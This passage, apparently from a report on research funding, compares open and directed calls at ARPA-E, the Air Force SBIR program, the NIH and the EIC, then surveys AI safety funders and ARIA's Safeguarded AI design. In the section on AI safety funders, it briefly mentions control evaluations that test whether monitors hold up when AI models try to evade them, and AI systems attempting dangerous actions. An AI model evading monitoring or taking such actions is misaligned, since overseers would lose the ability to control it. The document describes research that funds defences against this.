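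The other two fusion projects in OPEN 2018 did widen the range of approaches the agency funded, because theirs were outside ALPHA's focus. Both ran into delays during the pandemic. CTFusion ran experiments on its upgraded machine for only four or five months before its funding ran out, and Princeton Fusion Systems missed its key heating milestones. Hsu and colleagues consider it an open question whether either approach is viable.

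ARPA-E also gave these separate awards some of the advantages of a program. In 2019 it funded eight projects to build measuring instruments that could be moved between fusion experiments. Such instruments can cost as much as the experiment itself, so a small team would rarely buy its own. Teams from Livermore and Los Alamos took theirs to Zap and helped confirm that its plasma had passed 1 keV, or roughly 10 million degrees. Hsu and colleagues credit these independent measurements with reassuring investors, who have put more than $330 million into the company. ARPA-E had spent less than $15 million on the Z-pinch and the measurements.

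Of BETHE's 17 competitively chosen projects, 11 developed fusion designs or components, and six provided modeling or measurements to the others. ARPA-E wanted at least two or three of the cheaper designs to reach 1 keV for the first time. By 2025 only Zap had done so, and most of its ARPA-E money had come through OPEN 2018. A machine at the University of Wisconsin had started operating and might also reach 1 keV.

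BETHE looks stronger on forming companies. Five of its university and laboratory projects led to privately funded companies, including Thea Energy. Thea's founders, at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, had planned to build part of a fusion device from permanent magnets, but the price of neodymium more than tripled, so they switched to superconducting coils and never finished the original project. In July 2026 Thea won a $20 million SCALEUP award, according to Fusion Energy Base.

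These results are impressive but very uneven. Projects from BETHE and the related calls had raised over $500 million by May 2025, not counting Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and Zap accounted for roughly two-thirds of that. Hsu managed the programs he wrote about and now works for an investment firm, Lowercarbon Capital, so a less involved evaluator might describe the results differently.

ARPA-E has since made its largest commitment to fusion. Nuclear News' *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* (2026) reports that the agency will spend $135 million over 18 months, about as much as it has spent on fusion in all the years since 2014. ARPA-E's *Ensuring American Energy Dominance* (2026) claims a central role for the agency in creating an industry that "barely existed a decade ago". The agency probably did help, but investors had already put hundreds of millions of dollars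 into fusion companies before ALPHA, and Nehl and colleagues give that investment as a reason for starting the program.

### Do open calls inspire focused programs?

In a 2012 summary of its first OPEN round, ARPA-E stated that many of the projects "helped shape future agency programs". It gave no examples. Other documents describe influence in several directions:

| Direction of influence | Example | How good the evidence is |
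|---|---|---|
| From an OPEN proposal to a focused award | 24M lost in OPEN 2009 and won in BEEST | Strong |
| From a focused project to an OPEN award | ALPHA's Z-pinch team founded Zap, which won in OPEN 2018 | Strong |
| From OPEN applications to small themed groups | OPEN+ cohorts | Fairly strong; ARPA-E gave this reason |
| From OPEN projects to a new focused program | The first battery projects and GRIDS; OPEN 2018 and BETHE | Weak |

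Timing is a problem for the claim about the first round. ARPA-E started both GRIDS and BEEST in 2010, and the liquid-metal battery project began only in January of that year, so its results came too late to inspire either program. The proposals could have inspired them, since they must have given the staff a good picture of what researchers wanted to work on. The liquid-metal battery project and GRIDS also shared a program director, Mark Johnson.

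Scott Hsu, the program director who created BETHE, traces its main ideas to testimony he gave to Congress in April 2016. Before joining ARPA-E, he had led a Los Alamos project in ALPHA, an earlier focused program. BETHE came a year after the OPEN 2018 awards and continued their expansion into a wider range of fusion designs, but the main influence on it was ALPHA, through Hsu. This fits the National Academies' finding that most new programs start with ideas that directors bring to the job.

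Later OPEN rounds have also funded ideas from focused programs. The 2024 round funded a fusion blanket from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that came out of a modeling project in GAMOW, BETHE's sister program on materials and components.

Batteries follow a similar pattern. The National Academies counted 63 ARPA-E projects on storing electricity through 2014, 19 of them from OPEN rounds. Twelve of those 19 were in OPEN 2012, when the agency already had two focused programs on batteries. OPEN was clearly adding to a topic ARPA-E knew well rather than opening up an unknown area, though that may have been a good use of the money.

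The OPEN+ cohorts are the clearest case of influence in the direction that ARPA-E claimed. The Department of Energy (2018) announced 40 projects worth $98 million in OPEN 2018. ARPA-E soon began announcing more projects in small groups, each on one theme. Biofuels Digest's *ARPA-E Announces $11 Million for Fourth, Fifth OPEN+ Cohorts* (2019) reports that the high quality of the OPEN 2018 applications inspired these cohorts and that the agency planned nine. The first five covered nuclear energy materials, durable concrete, hydrogen and carbon production from methane, wastewater treatment, and agricultural sensors.

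In effect, ARPA-E used the applications in place of the workshops and months of study that precede a focused program. Applicants had proposed several good ideas on the same topic, and the agency then funded a group of them. But the wastewater and sensor cohorts together had seven projects, half as many as SWITCHES, so each could cover only a few approaches to its problem.

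## Evidence from the Air Force, the NIH and the European Innovation Council

Three other funders allow closer comparisons of open calls and focused programs than ARPA-E, whose record is not enough to determine which produces better results. The US Air Force ran open and tightly specified competitions at the same time and kept the scores of the companies that lost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds US medical research, has issued enough targeted calls for an economist to estimate what it costs to draw scientists to a chosen topic. The European Innovation Council (EIC), an EU funder of new technology, runs an open call and a set of themed calls every year.

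### Open topics at the Air Force

The Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR) pays small US companies to develop technology that federal agencies might use. The Air Force traditionally asked for specific technologies, such as an affordable, durable coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it began adding one open topic to each round, which let companies propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

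Howell and colleagues compared the two kinds of topic in a study that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2025. The Air Force reviewed both in the same way, sometimes with the same evaluators, but the competitions looked very different:

| | Open topics | Conventional topics |
|---|---|---|
| First award | about $50,000 for 3 months | about $150,000 for 9 months |
| Competitions in the main sample | 6 | 328 |
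| Average proposals per competition | 275 | 14 |
| Average proposals per winner | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Applicants with earlier venture capital | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| Applicants with an earlier patent | 15.2% | 11.7% |
| Applicants with an earlier defense contract | 11.3% | 15.8% |

The main sample contains 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Open applicants were more likely to come from the San Francisco Bay Area, Boston or New York, and less likely to be near an Air Force base. For some tests, Howell and colleagues used all 21,365 proposals they could find from 2003 onward. These records are incomplete because the Air Force accidentally destroyed several years of evaluations in 2016.

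The Air Force aimed its open topics at companies already developing something for the commercial market, rather than at research of every kind. A company used the first award to pay for a short study of whether its technology could work for the military, and to look for someone in the Air Force who might buy it.

### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

In each competition, evaluators scored the technology, the team and the commercial potential. The Air Force added up the scores and funded proposals from the top until the money ran out. Companies just above and just below the funding line usually had similar scores, so luck played a large part in which of them won. If the narrow winners later do much better than the narrow losers, the award is probably the reason.

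This method is called *regression discontinuity*. Researchers plot a later outcome against the applicants' rank, fit a line on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Suppose 10 percent of companies just below the cut-off later raise venture capital, compared with 22 percent of those just above it. The estimated effect of winning is then 12 percentage points.

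The comparison fails if evaluators can get a favorite above the cut-off. This would have been difficult at the Air Force because three evaluators scored each proposal independently and the budget determined the cut-off. Howell and colleagues found no suspicious cluster of companies just above the cut-off, and companies on either side had similar histories.

Regression discontinuity measures the effect of winning an award, which can differ greatly from how well the winners do. Among both winners and losers, conventional applicants had higher rates of patenting and defense contracting than open applicants. A simple count of patents, like the one available for ARPA-E's programs, could therefore have made the conventional topics look better.

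### What an award changed

Howell and colleagues followed the companies until early 2023, at least three years after the last award in the sample. The effects below are in percentage points:

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR | +11.4 | −8.6 (not significant) | 16.6% |
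| Venture capital | +11.8 | −0.6 (not significant) | 9.2% |
| Patent | +8.9 | −8.7 (weakly significant) | 11.2% |
| Highly original patent | +7.0 | −1.4 (not significant) | 3.6% |
| Two or more later SBIR awards | −0.7 (not significant) | +9.3 (weakly significant) | 3.1% |

A patent counts as highly original here if it draws on earlier patents from an unusually wide range of fields. Defense contracts outside SBIR matter because the military can't put an SBIR technology into use without such a contract. These contracts are an imperfect measure, because a company's later contract may be for a different product.

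An open award cost a third as much as a conventional one and seems to have achieved much more. An increase of 11.8 percentage points in the chance of raising venture capital means one additional company raises it for every eight or nine awards, at a cost of about $425,000 in first awards. That figure excludes the larger second awards that many winners went on to receive. Howell and colleagues also describe the venture capital effect as 178 percent of the average, but using the average in their own results, it is about 128 percent.

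The size of the advantage is quite uncertain. For defense contracts, the gap between the two kinds of award was 20 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 39. Part of that gap exists because winners of conventional awards did worse than applicants who narrowly lost, which may be chance. In the larger sample of 21,365 proposals, the effects of conventional awards were much closer to zero. The gap for defense contracts fell to 9 points, and the gaps for venture capital and patents were about 11 points each. These are probably better estimates, although they mix first-time and repeat applicants.

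All the open awards came from six competitions, and the usual statistical methods can exaggerate certainty when there are so few. A test designed for small samples gave broadly similar results.

### The companies or the call?

Open topics attracted different companies, which might explain why the topics succeeded. If so, the Air Force could have achieved similar results by encouraging more start-ups to apply for conventional topics. Howell and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

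Adjusting for each company's age and size and for 25 narrow fields of technology barely changed the results. Young companies didn't account for all of the benefit either. The gain in venture capital came from the younger half of the sample, but the gains in defense contracts and highly original patents were clearest in the older half.

Howell and colleagues also compared the conventional topics with one another. They used software to measure how much the wording of proposals varied within each topic, and treated topics with more variation as more open. In the most open third, the effect of winning on a company's chance of a patent was about 7 percentage points better than in the rest, or 6 after adjustments. The effect on venture capital did not clearly differ. This comparison is especially useful because all these topics belonged to the same conventional program, whereas the separate open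 topics also had smaller awards, shorter deadlines and a different purpose. But a topic's proposals could also vary because its description was so vague that applicants misunderstood it.

Finally, they studied 507 companies that had applied for a conventional topic and later for an open one. Winning the open award raised their chance of a defense contract by about 15 percentage points and of a highly original patent by about 10. Their chance of raising venture capital rose by about 6 points, but this estimate was not reliably different from zero. Winning a conventional award had almost no effect on such companies.

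In a worst-case calculation, hidden differences between the companies could explain about half of the gap in defense contracts and venture capital. So openness itself seems to matter, but some of the advantage may well come from differences in who applied.

Matching money is another possible explanation. In the later open topics, the Air Force offered to match outside money that companies raised before their second award. Howell and colleagues found an effect of similar size in the topics without this offer, but there were too few companies to rule out zero effect.

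### Narrow topics and repeat winners

Conventional awards clearly increased a company's chance of only one outcome, winning more SBIR awards. The estimate for 2017 to 2019 is only weakly significant, but the estimate for 2003 to 2016, before the open topics existed, is more certain, at about 6 percentage points. Critics call companies that live on these awards "SBIR mills". A company that expects its next award to come from the same program has less reason to look for investors or to protect an invention for the commercial market.

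Open topics may avoid this problem. Nearly all the companies that applied to them in 2020 had won no Air Force SBIR award in the previous three years, compared with about 60 percent of applicants to conventional topics in 2019. But the open topics were only two years old then, and few companies can become dependent on a program that quickly.

The Department of Energy's own SBIR program had better results, even though it also sets the topics. In an earlier study, Howell found that its first awards had strong positive effects on patents and venture capital. The department's topics are much broader than the Air Force's, which leaves companies more room to choose a problem. One covers rare earth elements and critical minerals. In 2019, about half of the department's awards went to companies that hadn't won in the previous three years, compared with about a quarter at the Defense Department.

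The problem may therefore be very narrow topics and a closed circle of applicants, rather than having a topic at all. ARPA-E's focused programs fall between very narrow topics and no topic. Its solar program, MOSAIC, set strict targets but left the design to the teams. The Air Force's results are evidence against overly detailed specifications, but weaker evidence against a program like MOSAIC.

### Small awards and a very large customer

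Howell and colleagues think a $50,000 award could change a company's prospects so much because of the access that came with it, more than the money itself. A company could tell investors that the Air Force was interested, and it could apply for a second award, which averaged about $830,000. It could then seek contracts from the Defense Department, which has an enormous budget for buying equipment. One early winner was Anduril, a start-up that makes military hardware and software. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and it won at least $756 million in defense contracts through 2023. However, Anduril already had venture capital and might well have won defense contracts without the open award.

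A funder that doesn't buy what it funds can't make the same implicit promise, so its open calls may do less for companies. But some evidence suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on the military. The advantage of open awards was larger among companies outside the defense and aerospace industry, and the Department of Energy's SBIR awards worked without a large customer behind them.

The bigger limitation for a research funder is that the Air Force's open topics mainly supported new uses for technology that companies were already developing. Little research can be done in three months with $50,000. An average ARPA-E project receives more than 50 times as much money and may begin with little more than a promising laboratory result. The Air Force study is therefore good evidence that companies know of useful products the funder has overlooked, but weaker evidence that scientists would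 choose better research questions than a program director.

The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC, 2022) raised other objections to earlier drafts. It represents small technology companies, some of which benefit from conventional topics. It calculated from federal contract records that the Navy's SBIR program produced $2 in follow-on contracts for every dollar spent, twice the Air Force's ratio. It also cited an Air Force figure of $2.7 billion in follow-on money for conventional projects in 2018 alone. These figures don't contradict the main result, because they can't show how many of those contracts the companies would have won anyway.

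But the totals suggest that a few contracts may be worth more than all the others combined. Howell and colleagues mainly measured whether a company won any contract worth at least $50,000. They got similar results using the logarithm of the dollar amounts, which gives fairly little extra weight to a rare, enormous success.

SBTC's complaint about venture capital is more serious. The law doesn't allow agencies to use venture capital as a criterion for SBIR awards, yet all the winners of the Air Force's largest follow-on awards had already raised some. Howell and colleagues report that about half of all applicants for a second award won, but that every applicant that had raised venture capital in the year after its first award was successful. So venture capital was partly a result of the program and partly a way to succeed in it. Investors may have backed open winners because they expected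 more Air Force money to follow, so their investment is weak evidence that the technology was good. This objection applies less to the results for patents and defense contracts.

The study also had close ties to the Air Force. Rathje, one of its four authors, worked there, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research. That gave them access to the confidential scores the comparison depends on.

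### What it costs to move a scientist at the NIH

A conventional topic is useful only if capable people are willing to work on it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to persuade them. The NIH gives many of its grants to scientists who propose their own questions, but it also issues *requests for applications*, which set aside money for a topic the agency has chosen. Scientists can ignore these calls and apply for ordinary grants instead, so their decisions show how much money they would need to change direction.

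Myers measured how far each call was from a scientist's previous work by comparing the wording of the scientist's published abstracts with the call's research objectives, according to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH). Scientists who had often used the same terms counted as close to the call. The measure is crude, since two laboratories can describe the same work in different words. Random errors of this kind would probably make distance look less important than it is.

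He then estimated how distance and money each changed the chance of applying, accounting for scientists' expectations of how many rivals would apply. Both mattered, but similarity to past work mattered far more, according to the American Economic Association's summary. Comparing the two effects shows how much extra funding would make a more distant scientist as likely to apply as a closer one.

In a 2018 draft, Myers calculated that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which he considered a fairly small move, took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The draft's summary appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published version's summary describes the cost only as substantial, so the draft's figures are best treated as a rough guide.

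If a grant four times the ordinary size is $1 million a year larger, the ordinary grant is about $333,000 a year and the larger one about $1.33 million. A funder with $20 million a year could support 60 scientists who stay on their own topics or 15 who move one standard deviation. The new topic would have to be four times as valuable to justify moving them.

A directed agenda is much cheaper if enough good scientists already work close to the topic, because ordinary grants will attract them. But it also changes less of what scientists study, since many of them might have done similar work anyway. The funder changes the most when few people work on the problem, which is also when it has to pay the most to attract them. It may even have to pay everyone the higher amount, because a call usually offers the same terms to all applicants, however close their current work is to the topic.

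Myers also estimated how productive the resulting grants were. In the draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research looked about equal. In the published version, he found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which might more than make up for the extra cost. A funder may therefore get better researchers for its money even if it shifts their research only a little.

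The estimates come from biomedical scientists, many of whom have laboratories, equipment and staff suited to one kind of work. Researchers who need little equipment or are just starting out may be cheaper to draw into a new area. The data also cover only 2002 to 2009. The NIH has changed a good deal since then, and Ginexi argues in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* that its whole system for announcing priorities and reviewing proposals is now being fundamentally restructured.

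### Pathfinder Open and Pathfinder Challenges

The EIC's Pathfinder scheme funds research on radically new technologies, up to a demonstration that the basic idea works. Pathfinder Open accepts proposals in any field. In Pathfinder Challenges, program managers choose a few themes each year and set objectives for them. Both calls offer grants of up to about €4 million.

The Challenges resemble ARPA-E's focused programs quite closely. Program managers look for competing or complementary approaches to each theme, then manage the winners as a group. Themes in the 2025 round included crops that can withstand a changing climate and teams of robots for construction sites.

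The table combines figures from Garcia's *EIC Pathfinder 2026* with later announcements. Success rates are funded projects divided by full proposals, because the EIC has no concept-paper stage.

| Year of call | Open: proposals | Open: funded | Open: success rate | Challenges: proposals | Challenges: funded | Challenges: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 868 | 60 | 6.9% | 403 | 42 | 10.4% |
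| 2022 | 858 | 66 | 7.7% | 436 | 49 | 11.2% |
| 2023 | 783 | 62 | 7.9% | 365 | 46 | 12.6% |
| 2024 | 1,110 | 45 | 4.1% | 401 | 32 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 2,069 | 44 | 2.1% | 647 | 30 | 4.6% |
| 2026 | 2,103 | 43 | 2.0% | 1,138 | about 24 (estimate) | about 2% (estimate) |

*EIC awards €118 million to 30 breakthrough research projects* (European Innovation Council, 2026) reports the results of the 2025 Challenges. For the 2026 Open call, *EIC Pathfinder Open 2026 call continues to attract strong interest* (European Innovation Council, 2026) reports the number of proposals, and *EIC Pathfinder Open 2026* (Mugur, 2026) reports the number of winners. The 2026 Challenges closed only in October, with a record number of proposals according to *EIC Pathfinder Challenges 2026* (Mugur, 2026). The estimate of 24 winners for the 2026 Challenges assumes that the EIC spends its planned €96 million and that grants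 are as large as in 2025.

From 2021 to 2025, applicants to the Challenges were about one and a half to two times as likely to win as applicants to the open call. If the estimate for 2026 is right, that advantage has disappeared. The EIC now receives an enormous number of proposals even when it sets a theme, at least when the themes are as broad as healthy aging and trustworthy AI.

The number of proposals also varied widely by theme within a single year. The European Innovation Council (2025) reported 247 proposals for devices that turn waste into fuels and materials, but only 93 for construction robots. The EIC planned to divide the money about equally, enough for seven or eight projects on each theme, so success rates would have been about 3 percent for waste and 8 percent for robots.

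Applicants do a lot of work for these odds. The technical part of an Open proposal can run to 22 pages, and the 2026 call received 49 proposals for every winner. If each took 116 hours, the average that astronomers reported for one application, applicants spent about 5,700 hours per award. That is more than the 4,350 hours estimated for ARPA-E's first OPEN round, where most applicants wrote only a short concept paper. The true Pathfinder figure is probably higher, because the average proposal had about six partners. A larger budget may help a little. The EIC's 2027 program is worth over €1.8 billion, according to the European Innovation Council's *EIC Funding opportunities in 2027*, up from €1.4 billion in 2026, but this also has to fund all its other schemes.

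The two calls have different applicant pools, because the European Innovation Council accepts single organizations in the Challenges but requires at least three partners from different countries for an Open proposal. Yet the winners were similar types of organizations. In the 2025 Open call, 48 percent of participants were universities and 27 percent were private companies, according to ERA Portal Austria's *44 new EIC Pathfinder projects are awarded over €140 million funding* (2025). In that year's Challenges, 41 percent were universities or other higher education institutions and 29 percent were companies. These categories are too broad to show whether the Open call reached less established researchers.

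Success rates can't show which call leads to better research. The oldest Pathfinder projects come from the 2021 calls, and patents from ARPA-E projects took an average of four years, so even the oldest Pathfinder projects have had little time to produce results.

The Open call would eventually suit an Air Force-style study, because evaluators rank the proposals by score. If two proposals tie on their overall scores and on their separate scores for excellence and impact, the EIC turns to factors that have little to do with the science, such as the gender balance among work package leaders. Only 2 percent of proposals succeed, so there should be many strong ones just below the line to compare with the winners. The Challenges would be harder to study, because the EIC also considers how well projects fit together.

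### Where the results agree and conflict

An open call isn't necessarily more competitive than a directed one. At ARPA-E, proposals to focused programs were about five times as likely to win as those to OPEN rounds. But at the Air Force, open proposals were nearly three times as likely to win as conventional ones, and at the EIC, open and directed proposals may now have equal odds.

In both the Air Force and NIH studies, specified calls mostly attracted people who were already close to the topic. Conventional Air Force applicants were more likely to have defense contracts, and NIH scientists strongly preferred calls that matched their previous work. This weakens the argument that a directed agenda can build a new field, at least if the funder does little more than publish a call and offer money. ARPA-E also holds workshops and brings its teams together every year, and neither study tested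 whether these activities help.

The evidence conflicts most clearly on the value of specified funding, which seemed to achieve almost nothing at the Air Force but may have been worth the extra cost at the NIH. However, Howell and colleagues estimated what an award changed for a company, whereas Myers estimated how productive the grants were, which depends heavily on who received them. Excellent scientists can make a targeted program look productive even if they would have done equally good work without it. NIH calls may also leave more room for ideas than an Air Force request for a particular aircraft coating.

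The Air Force study provides the only direct evidence on whether applicants know of opportunities the funder has missed, and it supports the idea that they do. The higher rate of defense contracts also suggests that an open call need not attract an overwhelming number of ideas the funder can't use. Myers's results are only indirect evidence. If it costs so much to move scientists away from their chosen topics, they may know something that makes those topics worth keeping, or they may simply find it hard to change.

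None of the three comparisons tests whether shared targets help reviewers choose better projects, or whether projects are worth more together. The EIC designed its Challenges to make projects worth more together, and its board wants more of them. But the Air Force has been aiming to spend 80 percent of its SBIR budget on open topics. Both could be right, because a company with a finished product can often succeed alone, while early research may depend much more on what other teams discover.

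## How AI safety funders have asked for proposals

AI safety researchers look for ways to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm and to keep them under human control, even if the systems become more capable than people. AI companies do some of this research themselves, and philanthropists and governments pay for much of the rest. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in late 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose figures are partly estimates, reports that Coefficient gave about $400 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total from the 11 funders listed. Coefficient expected to give about $1 billion in 2026.

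The table starts with the most open call and ends with the most directed program. Selection rates are awards divided by all first-stage applications.

| Call | Who chose the problem | Money | Applications | Awards | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023 to March 2024 | Applicants | $6.3 million | 825 | 159 | 19% |
| Alignment Project, first round, 2025 | Applicants, within two broad questions | up to £27 million | over 800 | 60 | at most 7.5% |
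| Coefficient Giving's technical request, 2025 | Applicants, mostly within 21 listed areas | about $40 million planned | no count | no count | no count |
| Safeguarded AI: theory, 2024 | ARIA, with room for related problems | up to £3.5 million in the first year | no count | 22 | no count |
| Safeguarded AI: applications, 2024 | ARIA chose the method, applicants the industry | £5.4 million | no count | 9 | no count |
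| Safeguarded AI: cybersecurity, 2026 | ARIA chose the method and field, applicants the software or hardware | £22 million | no count | 8 | no count |

The *Safeguarded AI* program page of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) lists every call but not how many people applied.

Two older calls fall between Coefficient's list and ARIA's program. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, with Open Philanthropy, opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program of about $20 million for research on the safety of whole systems that contain machine learning. That December, OpenAI offered $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its suggested topics included how a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team five months later, so grantees presumably lost the people there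 who were most interested in their results.

### Small grants for almost any idea

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) came closest to a fully open call. From 2017 it made small grants for work on threats to humanity's future, mostly from AI, and anyone could apply without an introduction. EA Funds, which hosted it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. For many recipients, the grant was their first funding. In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, the fund also stressed its support for safety researchers outside the major AI laboratories and for "weirder" projects.

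The fund accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19 percent, according to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). In the previous 16 months it had accepted 37 percent, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The grants it recommended fell from about $810,000 a month to $570,000, while applications rose from an estimated 55 a month to 75. Because the average grant stayed at about $40,000, those two changes are enough to halve the acceptance rate, even if the proposals were no worse.

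Most of the fund's open applications were not obviously unusable. Its managers rejected about a quarter without a full review in the earlier period and 19 percent in the later one.

The number of applications was a bigger problem. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a former manager wrote that the fund had grown from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023 and had not stayed fast or reliable. Half of applicants between January 2022 and April 2023 heard back within 29 days, but the average wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time. In early 2025 the fund tried returning to fixed rounds, hoping to make response times predictable and to reset its standards as the amount of money available changed.

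Some applicants also doubted that the call was as open as it looked. *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything* pointed out that the fund welcomed proposals on other global catastrophes, such as nuclear war, but its author couldn't find a recent grant for one outside AI and biosecurity. The author and several acquaintances had applied for such projects. Their proposals may have been weak, but a funder with strong preferences wastes applicants' time if it doesn't publish a list of its priorities.

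The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed it in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds, and a new AI fund* says that the managers, most of whom made grants alongside research, policy work or other jobs, thought they had better uses for their time. Many of the grants that most excited the fund's lead, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, were also legally awkward for its host charity. These reasons have little to do with open calls.

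EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) with the Transformative AI Fund, which aims to accept applications at all times and usually makes grants of less than $150,000. The LTFF's lead did not want to pass on the fund's name, because its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. So an open call may depend on its staff almost as much as a focused program depends on its director.

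There seems to be no study comparing what the LTFF's grantees went on to achieve with what its rejected applicants did. The fund accepted 159 applicants and rejected 666 in 11 months, which is plenty for such a comparison.

### Two questions for researchers in any field

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project with a coalition of other funders. AISI's *The Alignment Project* sets out two priority questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they are trying to, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Almost any technical work on alignment could fit under one of these questions. AISI invited people who had never thought about alignment, because it expected the solution to need many kinds of expertise.

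The invitation seems to have reached many people. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, fewer than two per institution on average, so a few large laboratories can't have dominated the pool. The winning projects are in fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics, but that doesn't show how many of the winners were new to AI safety. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced that two of its researchers had won. Both already held national research chairs in AI, so they were not new to AI itself.

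AISI shortlisted 101 applicants, about one in eight, and funded 60 of them. ARPA-E let through a similar share of first-stage proposals in its 2012 and 2015 OPEN rounds, but funded only about one in six of the applicants who then wrote a full application. AISI's applicants therefore wrote fewer than two full applications for each award, compared with about six at ARPA-E. That lower ratio saves a good deal of work in a call that funds only 7 percent of applicants.

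One reason may be that AISI's staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before the final review. Applicants chose the problem, but the funder had some influence on how they would tackle it. AISI gave grants of £50,000 to £1 million and can also provide computing power and regular advice from its own alignment researchers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million available. The winners have had less than a year to produce results.

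### A list of 21 areas

Coefficient Giving offered applicants much more direction. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) described 21 research areas in technical AI safety, and the funder planned to spend about $40 million on them over five months. It starred its eight favorites, including control evaluations, which test whether a monitoring system would still work if the AI models it monitors were trying to evade it. It marked three other areas with a dagger, warned that it would hold proposals in them to a high standard, and advised applicants who could choose a different area to do so.

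One of the dagger areas was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning entirely new research agendas. Someone with an idea unlike anything on the list could therefore apply, but faced a higher bar than someone proposing another test of a known weakness. Coefficient also expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas, but gave priority to proposals within them.

The descriptions were still much less specific than ARPA-E's targets for MOSAIC. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, Coefficient wanted methods other than the currently popular one, but didn't say how well they had to perform. Reviewers therefore had no common measure of success, although they were working from the same set of topics.

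The first stage of applying was only a 300-word expression of interest, and Coefficient aimed to reply within two weeks. If each one took three hours, 800 of them would take 2,400 hours, about as much work as applicants did for each award in ARPA-E's 2012 and 2015 OPEN rounds. Coefficient asked people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant, partly to find out how much demand there was. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million and pay for anything from computing costs to a new research organization.

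The list's main weakness, which Coefficient acknowledged, is that it was biased toward areas its evaluators knew. Coefficient also wrote that these areas weren't meant to be the most important ones. Comments on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) suggest that the bias is strong. Mendel is a grantmaker at Coefficient, and one of his colleagues wrote that without him the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague didn't know those fields nearly as well. ARPA-E's choice of topics similarly depends on whom it hires, but ARPA-E is one of many energy funders, whereas Coefficient provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

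Another commenter made a harsher version of this complaint, arguing that most of Coefficient's grantmakers don't understand the hardest parts of alignment well enough to fund the work that experts on those parts consider useful. The commenter suggested giving some of those experts money to distribute themselves. The commenter was taking one side in a long-running dispute about which research matters and wanted different work funded, but Coefficient's own admission makes the general worry credible.

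A list can also help people who never receive a grant. A third commenter uses Coefficient's request for proposals to help newcomers think of experiments to run. Similarly, the cost target set by GRIDS, ARPA-E's grid storage program, reportedly became a benchmark for the battery industry.

Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. He writes requests, pitches ideas to researchers and steers applicants toward more ambitious plans. In his best example, the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing power for one experiment. After several conversations, Coefficient gave Gross and a colleague $1 million to start something larger, and they founded Theorem, a company that uses mathematical proofs to check software. The founders have said they would probably not have tried anything so ambitious without the grant. Mendel told the story to attract job applicants, so it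 is presumably one of his greatest successes.

His team gave $40 million in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025, including grants made outside the request. He believes the impact per dollar held roughly steady as spending grew, but gives no measurements.

### Safeguarded AI's original plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI is the closest parallel to an ARPA-E focused program. Its first program director, David Dalrymple, wrote a detailed technical thesis and planned to divide the program's £59 million among teams whose work would fit together.

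Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, began with the limits of testing. A company can ask an AI model thousands of questions, or pay skilled people to try to make it misbehave. If they find a problem, the model is unsafe. If they don't, it may still be unsafe, because users will do things the testers never tried. He wanted a guarantee that covers every situation in a defined set *I*, including those nobody has tested:

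P(unsafe outcome | situation *C*) ≤ *p*, for every *C* in *I*.

For example, the limit might be a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI system harms somebody who would have been fine if the system had done nothing. Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper" process to establish such limits. For an AI system that runs a power grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. AI models help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of safety. People audit both.
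2. Developers train an AI system to run the grid, in a form that makes its behavior easier to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the system stays within the agreed risk.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof. If the proof holds, the operators can use the system. If not, the developers use the failures to train it further.

The checker would catch any mistakes made by the AI model that finds the proof, so nobody has to trust that AI. People do have to trust the mathematical model of the grid, because if the engineers leave out a way for the grid to fail, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

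ARIA split the work into machine learning, applications, and tools for writing models and checking proofs. As in SWITCHES, ARPA-E's power electronics program, each part depended on the others. Dalrymple wanted the program to end with a demonstration, in at least one industry, of an AI system that performed better and more robustly than existing methods and would be worth billions of pounds if fully used there.

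He also hoped to persuade the world to use very powerful AI only inside such safeguards. In his simplified game-theory model, countries and companies might agree to this if the safeguarded route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Those numbers were conditions for an agreement, not an engineering target for the teams, as MOSAIC's cost per square meter was.

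### Who joined the program

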